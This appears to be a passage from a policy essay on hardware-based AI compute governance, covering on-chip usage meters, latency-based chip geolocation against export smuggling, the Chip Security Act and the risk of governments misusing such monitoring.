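*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how a chip could report on its own use. A meter inside the chip counts calculations or tracks some similar measure of activity. The chip signs the count with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read, so an inspector can confirm that the report came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. The inspector learns how much computing took place without seeing the model or the data.

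Suppose a company says it has trained no large model this year, but usage data from 20,000 of its chips show three months of almost constant work. The regulator would know to ask why. That would improve oversight of unreleased models, since officials can't ask about a model they have never heard of.

The meter would reveal much less about how the company used the model afterwards, because reading customers' private messages involves much the same calculations as summarising their invoices. Meters would probably not have exposed any of the ten cases in the table, most of which did not depend on such chips.

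*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters built into chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Cloud companies' billing records are already available. Software has also recognised AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to fool it. Ansari notes that no one has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Engineers like Volkswagen's, who programmed cars to cheat emissions tests, might find ways to evade it.

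Checking where a chip is would be easier. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules. To locate a chip, a server sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. A signal in fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. Several servers can narrow down the area. An owner who copied the chip's secret key to another chip could still fake the reply.

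In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who reviewed the options with colleagues at Georgetown University. He said that only these timed signals and physical inspections were good enough, and that in their simulations inspections never caught more smuggled chips per dollar than the signals did. He compared smuggling to an iceberg, because investigators know only about the schemes they have found. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the true total is twice what they see, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times as much.

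In November 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act would require some such check on exported chips. The semiconductor industry's trade association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Congressman Bill Foster said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had told him it could comply (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

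A March version of the bill would also accept "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), a non-lawyer, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence before anyone arrives. The Volkswagen case supports this point, since its laboratory tests were predictable.

Governments could misuse this kind of monitoring. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that officials might use hardware controls to watch legitimate research, hold back commercial rivals or deny computing power to people they dislike. O'Gara and colleagues discuss another option, in which a chip slows down or stops unless its owner keeps renewing a licence. The danger would be greatest there, because whoever issued the licences could switch off a critic's computers. A central store of reports would also attract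 hackers, and O'Gara and colleagues expect the public to remember the Clipper Chip.

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, replies that companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. This would limit government surveillance, but it would also leave companies to decide when their own customers look suspicious. Microsoft, for example, was slow to recognise a problem with Unit 8200.

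Some chip tracking is already secret. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments they thought likely to end up in China. The purpose may well have been legitimate, but outsiders could not check how officials chose the shipments.

A safer system would cover only the largest groups of chips and report totals instead of content. Its designers would publish how the meters work, so that researchers could look for back doors as they did with Dual_EC. The system would also log every request from the monitoring agency, and a separate body would inspect the log.

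The hardest question is whether governments would accept meters on their own chips. O'Gara and colleagues think the monitoring would presumably have to cover military and other government chips, but acknowledge that information about them is especially sensitive. Exempting these chips would protect real secrets, but it would also leave unmonitored the kind of organisation behind the five longest-hidden cases in the table.
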